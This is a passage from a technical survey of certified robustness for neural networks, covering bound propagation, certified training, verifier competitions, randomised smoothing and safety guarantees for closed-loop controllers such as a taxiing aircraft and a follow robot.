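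The total lies in [−0.2, 0.4], and the ReLU turns this into [0, 0.4]. A quicker way to get the first range is to take the unaltered total, 0.1, and add and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. For one neuron in the first layer, the range is exact. The whole calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

The bounds loosen in the next layer. Neuron A lies in [0.1, 0.5] and B in [0, 0.4], so interval arithmetic puts the margin A − B between 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The true range is 0.1 to 0.3, so the decision is safe, but the method can't prove it because its lower bound is negative. That bound combines the smallest A, which needs $x_1$ = 0.4, with the largest B, which needs $x_1$ = 0.6. No single input produces both, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for A and B depending on the same inputs. Each further layer starts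 from ranges that are already too wide, so the error tends to grow with depth.

Linear relaxations keep part of the missing information. They enclose each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs, so that shared inputs can cancel. For B, the best straight line above the ReLU on [−0.2, 0.4] gives

$$B\le\tfrac23(x_1-2x_2)+\tfrac{2}{15},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A-B\ge\tfrac13(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac{2}{15}.$$

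The right-hand side is lowest at (0.4, 0.1), where it is 0.033. That is below the true minimum of 0.1 but still positive, so it proves the decision safe.

At a budget of 0.12, the same calculation gives −0.007 and the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.06. A verifier can then split B into its on and off cases, which have minimum margins of 0.08 and 0.06, and the proof succeeds. This combination of quickly computed bounds and selective splitting, called branch and bound, is the basis of the best current verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also adjusts its linear functions by gradient steps to tighten the bounds.

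### Training on the bounds

Because the interval calculation is differentiable, it can replace the attack in adversarial training:

1. Pass the perturbation budget through the network to get a range for each class score.
2. Combine the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the others.
3. Compute the usual loss on this combination, which no real input may produce.
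4. Update the weights to lower that loss.

The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the loss under an attack is a lower bound. Training changes the weights until the ranges stay narrow enough to be useful. Starting with the full budget makes training unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the original method instead increased the budget slowly, which required hundreds of passes through the data.

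Training with tighter bounds has so far usually produced worse networks, contrary to expectation. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite the explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Interval bounds are loose, but they change smoothly with the weights. Researchers therefore train with loose bounds and verify the finished network with tight ones.

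Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, since it penalises the network for combinations that can't occur. Newer methods mix the bound with an attack. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. SABR instead uses an attack to find a dangerous point and propagates a small box around it, so the ranges start narrower. Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer guarantees robustness, and the guarantee comes from running a verifier after training.

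Two recent methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to copy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, in which the new network copies the teacher's internal features. In AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, the new network learns to match the class probabilities the teacher gives for the clean image, even when its own input is under attack.

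### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks are small by current standards, and most have seven layers.

| Method | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
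| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP, 2025 benchmark | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |

At the smaller budget, mixing attacks with bounds has raised certified accuracy by about 10 points and clean accuracy by 16. At the larger budget, certified accuracy has barely changed from that of plain interval training, and most of the progress has been in clean accuracy. The exception is SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs. Its design prevents any output from changing by more than the largest change to an input. Each score can therefore change by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε proves that no allowed perturbation can change the decision.

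The two MTL-IBP rows use the same basic method, and the newer network has higher clean and certified accuracy than AD-CERT at 2/255. Better tuning probably explains much of this. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, instead of picking one setting for each. They often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, and concluded that recent advances were smaller than their developers had claimed.

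AD-CERT's largest reported lead over CC-Dist depends on which CC-Dist networks are used for comparison. Melis and colleagues retrained both methods in the same software and found certified accuracies at 2/255 of 65.2 percent for AD-CERT and 59.8 percent for CC-Dist, a gap of 5.4 points. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks average 64.4 percent, which reduces the gap to less than 1 point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist.

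Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier's time limit. For the 2026 competition network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6 percent of images, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66.0 to 72.6 percent. A wider version had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3 percent, but the verifier timed out on 14.3 percent of images, so the wider network may be more robust.

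### Tested and certified accuracy at the same budget

De Palma compared networks of the same architecture using AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and a verifier that ran for up to 600 seconds per image. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images, and the other figures cover the whole test set.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
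| CC-Dist, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CC-Dist, 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained networks resisted more attacks, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them. A network can have a certified accuracy of zero because it has adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, or because it is robust but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. Melis and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own adversarially trained networks and could not verify any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds per image.

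By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' network became easier to verify after adversarial training. It had fewer than 100 neurons, few enough for a solver to work through the cases. A solver can verify networks the size of De Palma's only if they were trained to have tight bounds.

For CC-Dist, the tested and certified accuracies at 8/255 are only about a point apart, so little uncertainty remains about its true robust accuracy. At that budget, its clean accuracy is 23 points lower than that of adversarial training, and its tested robustness is about 5 points lower. The gap between tested and certified accuracy is much wider when comparing the best networks of each kind. RobustBench's leader at 8/255, which has 365 million parameters, has a tested accuracy of 73.7 percent, while SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4 percent. Certification also gets harder on larger images. On ImageNet images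 shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist averaged a clean accuracy of 28.6 percent and a certified accuracy of 14.1 percent, at a budget of only 1/255.

### How far to trust the verifier

The programs that produce certificates can have bugs, and the annual verification competition gives some idea of how often those bugs matter. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 event had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

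α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 of them by proof. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written largely by prompting an AI model), came a close second with 2,279 points. The organisers recorded one answer from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking the required counterexample, and none from Vibecheck. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955.

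Even these counts may miss some errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and notice a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

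Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, and different software may round differently. An input very close to a decision boundary can therefore get one label in the proof and another from the deployed network. The 2026 organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, which makes their verdicts repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they hold for other software.

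### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. It does not require analysing the network's interior, so it works for networks far too large for a solver.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below

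$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula holds because shifting the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. For a given $p_A$, a shift lowers the winning label's probability most when a flat boundary separates that label from the rest and the shift is straight towards it. A shift of size r then lowers the probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.64 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, where the vote is tied. With any other boundary, however irregular, the winner's probability after a shift of the same size is at least as high. The guarantee for the vote therefore holds for any network, whereas Ford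 and colleagues' relation between noise and adversarial error was exact only for linear classifiers.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a real network, so the verifier estimates it by sampling noisy copies of the input. To allow for sampling error, it replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence limit and $p_B$ with one minus that limit. Suppose σ = 0.5, 90 percent of the copies get the winning label, and the verifier accepts a 0.1 percent chance of error. If $p_A$ were known to be 0.9, the certified radius would be 0.64. With 200 copies, the lower limit is about 0.82 and the radius falls to 0.45. With 10,000 copies, the radius is about 0.61. Sample size also limits the largest radius the verifier can certify. If all the copies agree, the radius is 0.91 with 200 copies and only 1.91 with 100,000.

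At 10,000 copies per decision, a controller that makes 10 decisions per second would have to run the network 100,000 times per second. A 0.1 percent chance of error per certificate would also allow an average of up to 36 false certificates per hour. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it is lost if the controller uses the original network's single answer to save time.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a local linear approximation of the network. The network itself is not linear, so the certificate is a proof only if the calculation accounts for the approximation error.

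Smoothing works only if the original network can classify noisy inputs, so noise training has a role here that it lacked as a defence by itself. One comparison in the same paper used an older smoothing method with a different kind of noise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 12.8 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, while a network trained on noise reached 60.4 percent.

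The ℓ2 radius does not convert well to the ℓ∞ budgets used elsewhere. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 covers a uniform change of only about 3/255. De Palma accordingly describes smoothing as most effective for ℓ2 budgets.

Certificates from small samples can look more conservative than they are. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 points. The paper attributes this gap to sampling only 200 copies, but its attacks were computed on a different model and then transferred, so weak attacks could explain part of it.

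### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes inside its budget. A proof that changing pixels by up to 2/255 cannot alter a network's decision does not cover fog, glare or a rotated camera, which change many pixels by far more. Some verifiers can handle changes of this kind, but only over very small ranges. In one competition benchmark for indoor robots, verifiers check whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

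The certified answer may also be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which is possible because the test images are labeled. Inputs in real use have no labels, so a verifier can prove only that the network's answer would stay the same under small changes to the input. At 8/255, AD-CERT's network misclassifies 46 percent of unaltered test images, and a certificate doesn't show whether a given answer is one of these mistakes.

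If the perturbation budget is too large, an allowed change to an image can change its correct label, as happened with some of the images Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. A proof that the network gives every allowed version of such an image the same label would also prove that it mislabels some of them.

A certified accuracy of 66 percent means that proofs exist for 66 percent of the test images. It guarantees nothing about a new image, which needs its own proof. Exact verifiers, run with time limits of 600 to 1,000 seconds per image, can't produce that proof while a car is moving, except when quickly computed bounds settle the question immediately.

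Finally, a proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers had to decide what counts as "sufficiently close", and the proof does not cover an intruder just outside that distance. In a benchmark for object detectors, a network passes if at least one predicted box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A detector could pass and still report a pedestrian who isn't there, which might make a car brake hard on an empty road.

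## Guarantees for a system running in closed loop

A certificate for a single steering command does not guarantee that the whole drive is safe. The command may be stable but wrong. The certificate also covers only the current camera image, and the next image depends on where the car goes.

If a verifier certified every action in a run, an attacker within the budget could not change the run, so it would be as safe as it was without an attack. A single missing certificate breaks this argument, because the attacker may be able to force a different action at that step, taking the car into states that the other certificates don't cover. If 99 percent of decisions have certificates and the failures are independent, only 13 percent of 200-step runs are certified at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) note in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that one missing certificate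 makes the guarantee on total reward empty or impractical to compute.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

A classifier can attach a warning to an uncertified answer, but a robot still has to act. CARRL, which Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add to an already trained DQN, picks the action with the best guaranteed value:

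1. Take the observation, which may be false, and form the set of true states that could lie behind it. The budget can differ between inputs, so a robot can treat its goal as known and a pedestrian's position as uncertain.
2. Pass that set through the Q-network, using linear bounds, to get a lower bound on each action's value.
3. Take the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose going straight has a value of 0.9 at the observed state and turning has 0.7. Across the possible true states, going straight ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, because a pedestrian may be in the way, and turning ranges from 0.6 to 0.8. An ordinary DQN goes straight and CARRL turns. CARRL also calculates how much value its choice could lose compared with the best action for the true state. This is the highest upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound, or 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

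This certificate depends on the accuracy of the Q-network, the method's only model of the physical system. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal values, but Kumar and colleagues object that the method essentially guarantees the network's estimate, not the true reward. The certificate also covers only one decision at a time. Over 20 decisions, gaps of 0.4 add up to 8, in a task where reaching the goal earns 1.

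In a simulation with a robot and one moving obstacle, CARRL reduced collisions under attack and under random noise. Reward fell sharply once the assumed error exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues think that very cautious actions take the robot into states unlike those in its training, where the Q-network's values are no longer reliable. The guarantee assumes these values are reliable, so the defence can undermine that assumption.

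On the cart-pole, an attack of size 0.075 cut the time the pole stayed up from 200 steps to 105, and CARRL with an assumed error of 0.1 restored it to 200. Each decision took 0.68 milliseconds with CARRL and 0.24 without it.

Real sensor noise often has no hard limit. For Gaussian noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of two standard deviations, which covers about 95 percent of readings. The noise in a single sensor read 10 times per second would then exceed the budget about once every two seconds.

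### Certifying the reward of a whole episode

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy sees it and certifies the total reward, even if some actions change. The attacker may adapt to everything that has happened so far, but has one budget B for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2+\|\delta_2\|_2^2+\dots+\|\delta_T\|_2^2}\le B.$$

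The usual proof for randomised smoothing does not carry over directly. An adaptive attacker can choose later changes in response to earlier noise, so the attacked observations are no longer a shifted copy of the original cloud. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting nevertheless gives no advantage in the worst case. The worst possible attack is equivalent to spending the whole budget on one number in the first observation. If the smoothed policy reaches a certain reward with probability p when there is no attack, it does so under attack with a probability of at least

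$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

With p = 0.99 and σ = B = 0.2, the guaranteed probability is 0.91. However, a total budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps allows a change of only 0.014 per observation. If the attacker could change every observation by 0.2, B would be 2.8 and the guaranteed probability would be practically zero.

The proof needs no formula for the system's dynamics, but p normally comes from runs in a simulator, and the certificate then holds only for a system that behaves like the simulator. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of a run, so "no collision" could replace the reward threshold. The experiments certified reward on two Atari games and two simple control tasks. On Pong and the cart-pole, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under a practical attack.

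Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give the attacker an ℓ2 budget ε at every step and offer several certificates. One is a radius within which the current action stays the same, calculated from Q-values averaged over noisy observations. Another is a floor on a percentile of the total reward. Over H steps, the p-th percentile under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, where

$$p'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\big).$$

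The guarantee weakens as the episode gets longer. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, the median reward under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the unattacked rewards for a 100-step episode. This lower bound drops to the 16th percentile for 400 steps and below the 1st for 2,500 steps.

CROP can also search for an absolute lower bound on total reward. It uses the certified radii to list every action an attack could trigger, follows each one to its next state, and repeats the process there. The bound is the lowest total reward in the resulting tree. This method requires a deterministic environment, and the number of branches can grow very rapidly.

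Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods. RADIAL had the highest certified robustness on Freeway, and the version of SA-DQN trained with upper bounds had the highest on Pong, where the tree search gave useful floors only for small attacks. Some policies that scored the same under attack had very different certified floors. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed computing a floor on the average reward directly by optimisation.

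### The smallest sensor error that causes a crash

Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, certify safety instead of reward. From a given starting state, they look for the run that breaks a safety rule with the least sensor error:

1. Ask a verifier for the smallest error that would trigger each possible action.
2. Continue from the unexplored action that needs the least error, and simulate the next state.
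3. Stop at the first run that breaks the rule.

Because the search tries smaller errors first, no smaller error can cause a violation from that start within the allowed number of steps.

For a neural-network version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, errors of about 0.6 percent of each sensor's range (385 feet in distance and 2.3 degrees in angle) were enough to bring two aircraft together. For the cart-pole, errors of 1.6 percent were enough to cause failure within 15 steps. This result provides a rare check on the learned adversary that ATLA trains against, which first succeeded on the cart-pole at 1.65 percent. Two attacks based on simpler planning needed more than 10 percent.

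None of the failures that required the least error came from a single false reading. On ACAS Xu, most of these failures required errors in more than three quarters of the steps, so a filter that removes only isolated bad readings would not have prevented them.

The proof covers only one starting state and relies on the simulator. Krish and colleagues sampled many starting states to find the most vulnerable one, which gives no guarantee about the states they did not sample. They also took false readings that caused collisions under a simplified formation-flying controller and applied them to the original controller, which has continuous controls. The aircraft came close but did not collide, so a result for a simplified controller does not necessarily hold for the original.

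### Bounding every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis covers a whole set of starting states at once. It needs a formula for the dynamics, with limits on any disturbance, and repeats the same steps for each decision:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Enlarge it by the sensor error to get every possible observation.
3. Bound the network's output over those observations.
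4. Apply the dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps. If one does, the system may actually be able to reach that state, or the bounds may be too loose.

Loose bounds can grow quickly in a loop. In an invented example, a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. At each step, its controller reads x + e, where the error e is at most 0.1, and moves the car back by half the reading:

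$$x'=x-\tfrac12(x+e)=\tfrac12x-\tfrac12e.$$

A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.55 metres after one step and 0.325 after two. Interval arithmetic that treats the position and the steering command as unrelated gives bounds of 1.55 and 2.375 metres. If the lane edge is 2 metres from the centre, the calculation can't rule out the car leaving the lane, even though it can't happen. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of how the command depends on the position.

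In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combine this approach with existing network verifiers and stress that the guarantee depends on a bounded model of the dynamics. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) divides the state space into cells and finds every command the network could give in each cell. It then assumes the network could give any of those commands at any point in the cell, which is safe but pessimistic. In its experiments, the reachable set eventually stopped changing, so the result holds for all later time.

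More recent methods address the tightness of the bounds and more realistic motion. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) bounds the next state with a box and repeats the calculation at every step. Choosing between this and analysing many steps as one large computation involves a tradeoff between tightness and computing time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also bounds the system's continuous motion between decisions, while the controller holds its command constant. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes states that must reach a target, whatever the disturbance, from states that may reach it. A safety proof has to exclude every state that may reach a collision, while a proof that the system reaches its goal needs states that must reach it. The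 disturbance in FABRIC changes the next state, not the observation, so it does not directly describe a false sensor reading.

A worst-case analysis can also reject a system because of a manoeuvre that almost never happens. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) makes this objection about worst cases that require aircraft to accelerate in a very unlikely pattern. The objection is a good reason to use probabilities for natural disturbances, but it is much weaker when an attacker can choose the unlikely pattern on purpose.

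### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Step-by-step analysis usually ends after a fixed number of steps. A barrier function h can give a proof with no time limit. It must satisfy three conditions:

- h is zero or more at every starting state.
- h is negative at every unsafe state.
- If h is zero or more now, it is still zero or more at the next step, for every allowed sensor error and disturbance.

For the car in its lane, h = 1 − |x| works as a barrier function. A car within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.55 metres at the next step, so it can never get more than 1 metre away. Checking this single step removes the need to compute reachable sets for every future step.

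A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles near a target. The function is positive away from the target and falls at every step. Here |x| falls whenever it is above 0.1, so the car approaches the centre to within about 0.1 metres. Sensor error can prevent it from getting any closer.

For a complicated robot, nobody can write down such a function by hand, but a second network can learn one. The trainer fits the network on sampled states, uses a verifier to search for a state where a condition fails, and adds any counterexample to the training data. The process ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists in the region. The verifier has to analyse the controller, the dynamics and the learned function together, so the proof, like reachability analysis, relies on the formula for the dynamics. To cover attacks, the proof must also include every false observation within the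 budget.

Engineers also use barrier functions at runtime to change any command that would break the third condition. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) analyses such controllers by replacing each with a neural network and adding a bound on the difference between the controller and the network. It leaves systems with disturbances to future research.

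### A taxiing aircraft with an attacked camera

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, combine network verification with reachability analysis to protect an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Its state consists of its distance along the runway $p_x$, its distance from the centreline $p_y$ and its heading error θ. It moves at 5 metres per second, its wheels are 5 metres apart from front to back, and it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds:

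$$\begin{aligned}p_x'&=p_x+0.1\,(5\cos\theta+d_x),\\ p_y'&=p_y+0.1\,(5\sin\theta+d_y),\\ \theta'&=\theta+0.1\,(\tan\varphi+d_\theta).\end{aligned}$$

The steering angle φ is at most 12 degrees either way. The disturbances $d_x$ and $d_y$ are at most 0.02, and $d_\theta$ is at most 0.01. The aircraft is safe while it is within 10 metres of the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's state from an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.021.

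Earlier analysis had proved that, without interference, this estimator and controller keep the aircraft on the runway from most starting states. A PGD attack on the images steered the aircraft off the runway.

GUARDIAN does most of its work in advance. It computes a value V for each state, treating control as a game in which the steering tries to keep the aircraft safe and the disturbance tries to push it off:

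$$V_k(x)=\min\Big(c(x),\;\max_u\min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big).$$

Here c is the safety margin (negative off the runway), u is the steering command and f is the dynamics. Repeating the calculation until V stops changing covers an unlimited horizon. If V is zero or more, some steering response can keep the aircraft safe forever, provided the true state is known.

While the aircraft moves, GUARDIAN allows for not knowing the true state:

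1. Use a verifier to bound the estimator's output over every image within 0.021 of the one received.
2. Widen those bounds by the estimator's largest error on unattacked images. The true state lies somewhere in the resulting box.
3. Check whether the planned steering keeps V at zero or more from every state in the box, under every disturbance.
4. If it doesn't, use the steering with the best worst case.

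Suppose the aircraft is heading 10 degrees towards the edge. With full steering it needs about 0.9 seconds to straighten out and drifts about 0.4 metres in that time. If the attacker can shift the estimated position by 2 metres, the filter has to act when the aircraft appears to be 2.4 metres from the edge.

In the simulation, the filter kept the attacked aircraft on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, within the 0.1 seconds between decisions. For a short stretch, some states in the box were off the runway, and no steering could have made all of them safe. The filter commanded a full right turn, which was the safe direction for every state the aircraft could really have been in. All 100,000 simulated runs consistent with the observations stayed on the runway.

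The proof requires one steering direction to be safe for every state in the box that is close to danger. If the box reached both edges of the runway, no such direction would exist. The size of the box depends on the image, so nobody can rule this out in advance, and Rober and colleagues must check the condition while the system runs. If the check fails, the operator learns that the guarantee has lapsed, perhaps when it is most needed. The proof also relies on the dynamics, the disturbance limits and the estimator's error bound being correct. The images came from a flight simulator, and an error bound measured there may not hold on a real runway in rain.

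In a second example, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An ordinary reachability filter, which assumes the estimate is correct, let the vehicle leave the safe area in some attacked runs, while GUARDIAN kept it inside in all of them. Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function filters on a system with a single state variable. Two were safe but more conservative than GUARDIAN, and the third broke the safety limit. When the possible sensor error doubled, all three did worse, either guaranteeing only that the system would stay within a region larger than the safe one or finding no valid command. The comparison is small, and the barrier filters were designed for measurement error, not attacks.

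Scale is the main obstacle. Computing V requires a grid over the state variables. With 100 points per variable, an aircraft with three variables needs a million points and a robot with six needs a trillion. The theorem covers only systems with one control input, although some systems split into parts with one input each. The camera image also has only 128 pixels, far fewer than the images Lechner and colleagues used for driving.

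### Shields without a proof

GUARDIAN is a shield, a separate component that overrides unsafe actions. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built one for systems whose dynamics are unknown:

1. Search for small shifts in the system's state from which the original policy goes on to break a safety rule.
2. Train a detector to recognise the states that follow such a shift.
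3. Train a backup policy that earns reward for returning to states the detector considers safe.
4. Run the original policy, and switch to the backup when the detector raises an alarm.

The attacks move the system's true state, as a gust of wind or a bump would. The table shows how many attacks on the original policy the shield stopped and how much the number of unsafe states fell when the attacker searched again with the shield in place.

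| System | Attacks stopped | Fall in unsafe states after a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (PPO) | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopper (PPO) | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Ant (DDPG) | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| F-16 model | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Helicopter model | 100% | 100% |

On Humanoid and Hopper, the shield handled the attacks it had trained for, but a new search still found most of the original number of unsafe states, so the first column alone makes the shield look far more effective than it was. On the F-16 model, the shield worked well against both the trained attacks and the new search. The shields changed the average reward by only about 6 percent.

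Xiong and colleagues state that their method gives no verifiable guarantee. Some states are unrecoverable, such as when a robot already has too much forward momentum to avoid a fall. The detector may also miss attacks unlike those in its training data, and the backup policy may fail. The method doesn't rely on a formula for the dynamics, but the operator has to trust two more trained networks. The experiments shifted the true state, so they don't test false sensor readings, which could mislead both the detector and the policy.

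## Robots and simulated cars that performed worse after adversarial training

Most of the defences described so far ran only in simulation. In 2021, Lechner and colleagues tried robust training on a physical robot and found that ordinarily trained networks controlled it best. They concluded that adversarial training was not yet ready for robot learning, and their bigger study in 2022 mostly supported this. Later trials on robot arms have been more favourable, though they mostly measure something different.

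The robot has four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR scanner. A person switches it on or off with a gesture, and while it is on, it turns to face that person and stays about a metre away. The vision network sorts each camera image into "enable", "disable" or "idle". The follow network takes a scan of 541 distances and picks one of seven commands: stay, three ways of driving forward (straight, left or right) and three ways of driving backward. No hand-written rules correct either network's output.

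### Safety-domain training

The vision network went through ordinary adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For the follow network, the main danger was that the robot would drive into someone standing in front of it. Lechner and colleagues therefore replaced the small neighbourhood around each training example with a safety domain, which is any set of inputs $D_i$ that the designer chooses, together with a required answer $z_i$:

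$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_i}L\big(f_\theta(x),z_i\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on n examples. The second takes the worst loss in each of the k domains, weighted by λ. This is adversarial training without the first term and with each domain defined as everything within ε of a training example.

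For the follow network, the required answer was any command except driving forward. The domains came in three levels of strictness, and each level includes all the scans in the level before it:

- **Level 1:** three neighbouring readings near the middle of the scan are at most 20 centimetres, and all other readings are at most 3 metres.
- **Level 2:** one reading of at most 20 centimetres is enough.
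- **Level 3:** one close reading is enough, and the other readings can be up to 4 metres.

Interval bound propagation gave an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the finished networks were proven never to command forward movement inside their domains. Level 0 is ordinary training.

### What happened on the robot

Lechner and colleagues ran each network through seven scenarios with no attacker present. For the vision network, they counted the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off. The budget ε is measured in brightness levels out of 255.

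| Vision network | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attacked training images | 99.7% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy on unaltered validation images | 98.4% | 92.8% | 71.9% |
| Misread gestures | 2 | 2 | 18 |

For the follow network, they recorded whether the robot handled the whole scenario correctly.

| Follow network | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
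| Validation accuracy | 84.7% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 53.2% |
| Scenarios passed | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The trial was small, with one network per setting, but the jump to 18 misreadings is unlikely to be luck. If the errors were independent, two equally good networks would split 20 errors that unevenly about once in 2,500 comparisons. The difference between 7 and 5 scenarios is much weaker evidence, because equally good networks could easily differ by that much.

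The vision network at ε = 2 had also gained almost no robustness. On its own training images, under the attack used in training, it chose correctly among three answers 32.5 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing. This was probably because Lechner and colleagues tuned only the last few layers of a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, to avoid overfitting to 1,825 images. The frozen early layers had never been trained to resist attacks, and the last layers could not correct for this. In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tuned every layer of the same architecture on the same dataset, again at ε = 2. Accuracy was 98.7 percent on unaltered validation images and 96.0 percent on attacked ones. The 18 misreadings therefore came from a failed attempt at robustness, and a network that is actually robust may make fewer errors.

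The ordinary follow network drove best, but an attack could make it dangerous. Lechner and colleagues found scans that showed a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot, yet the network still output "forward". The other three networks are provably immune to such attacks, but the results from the seven scenarios did not reflect this.

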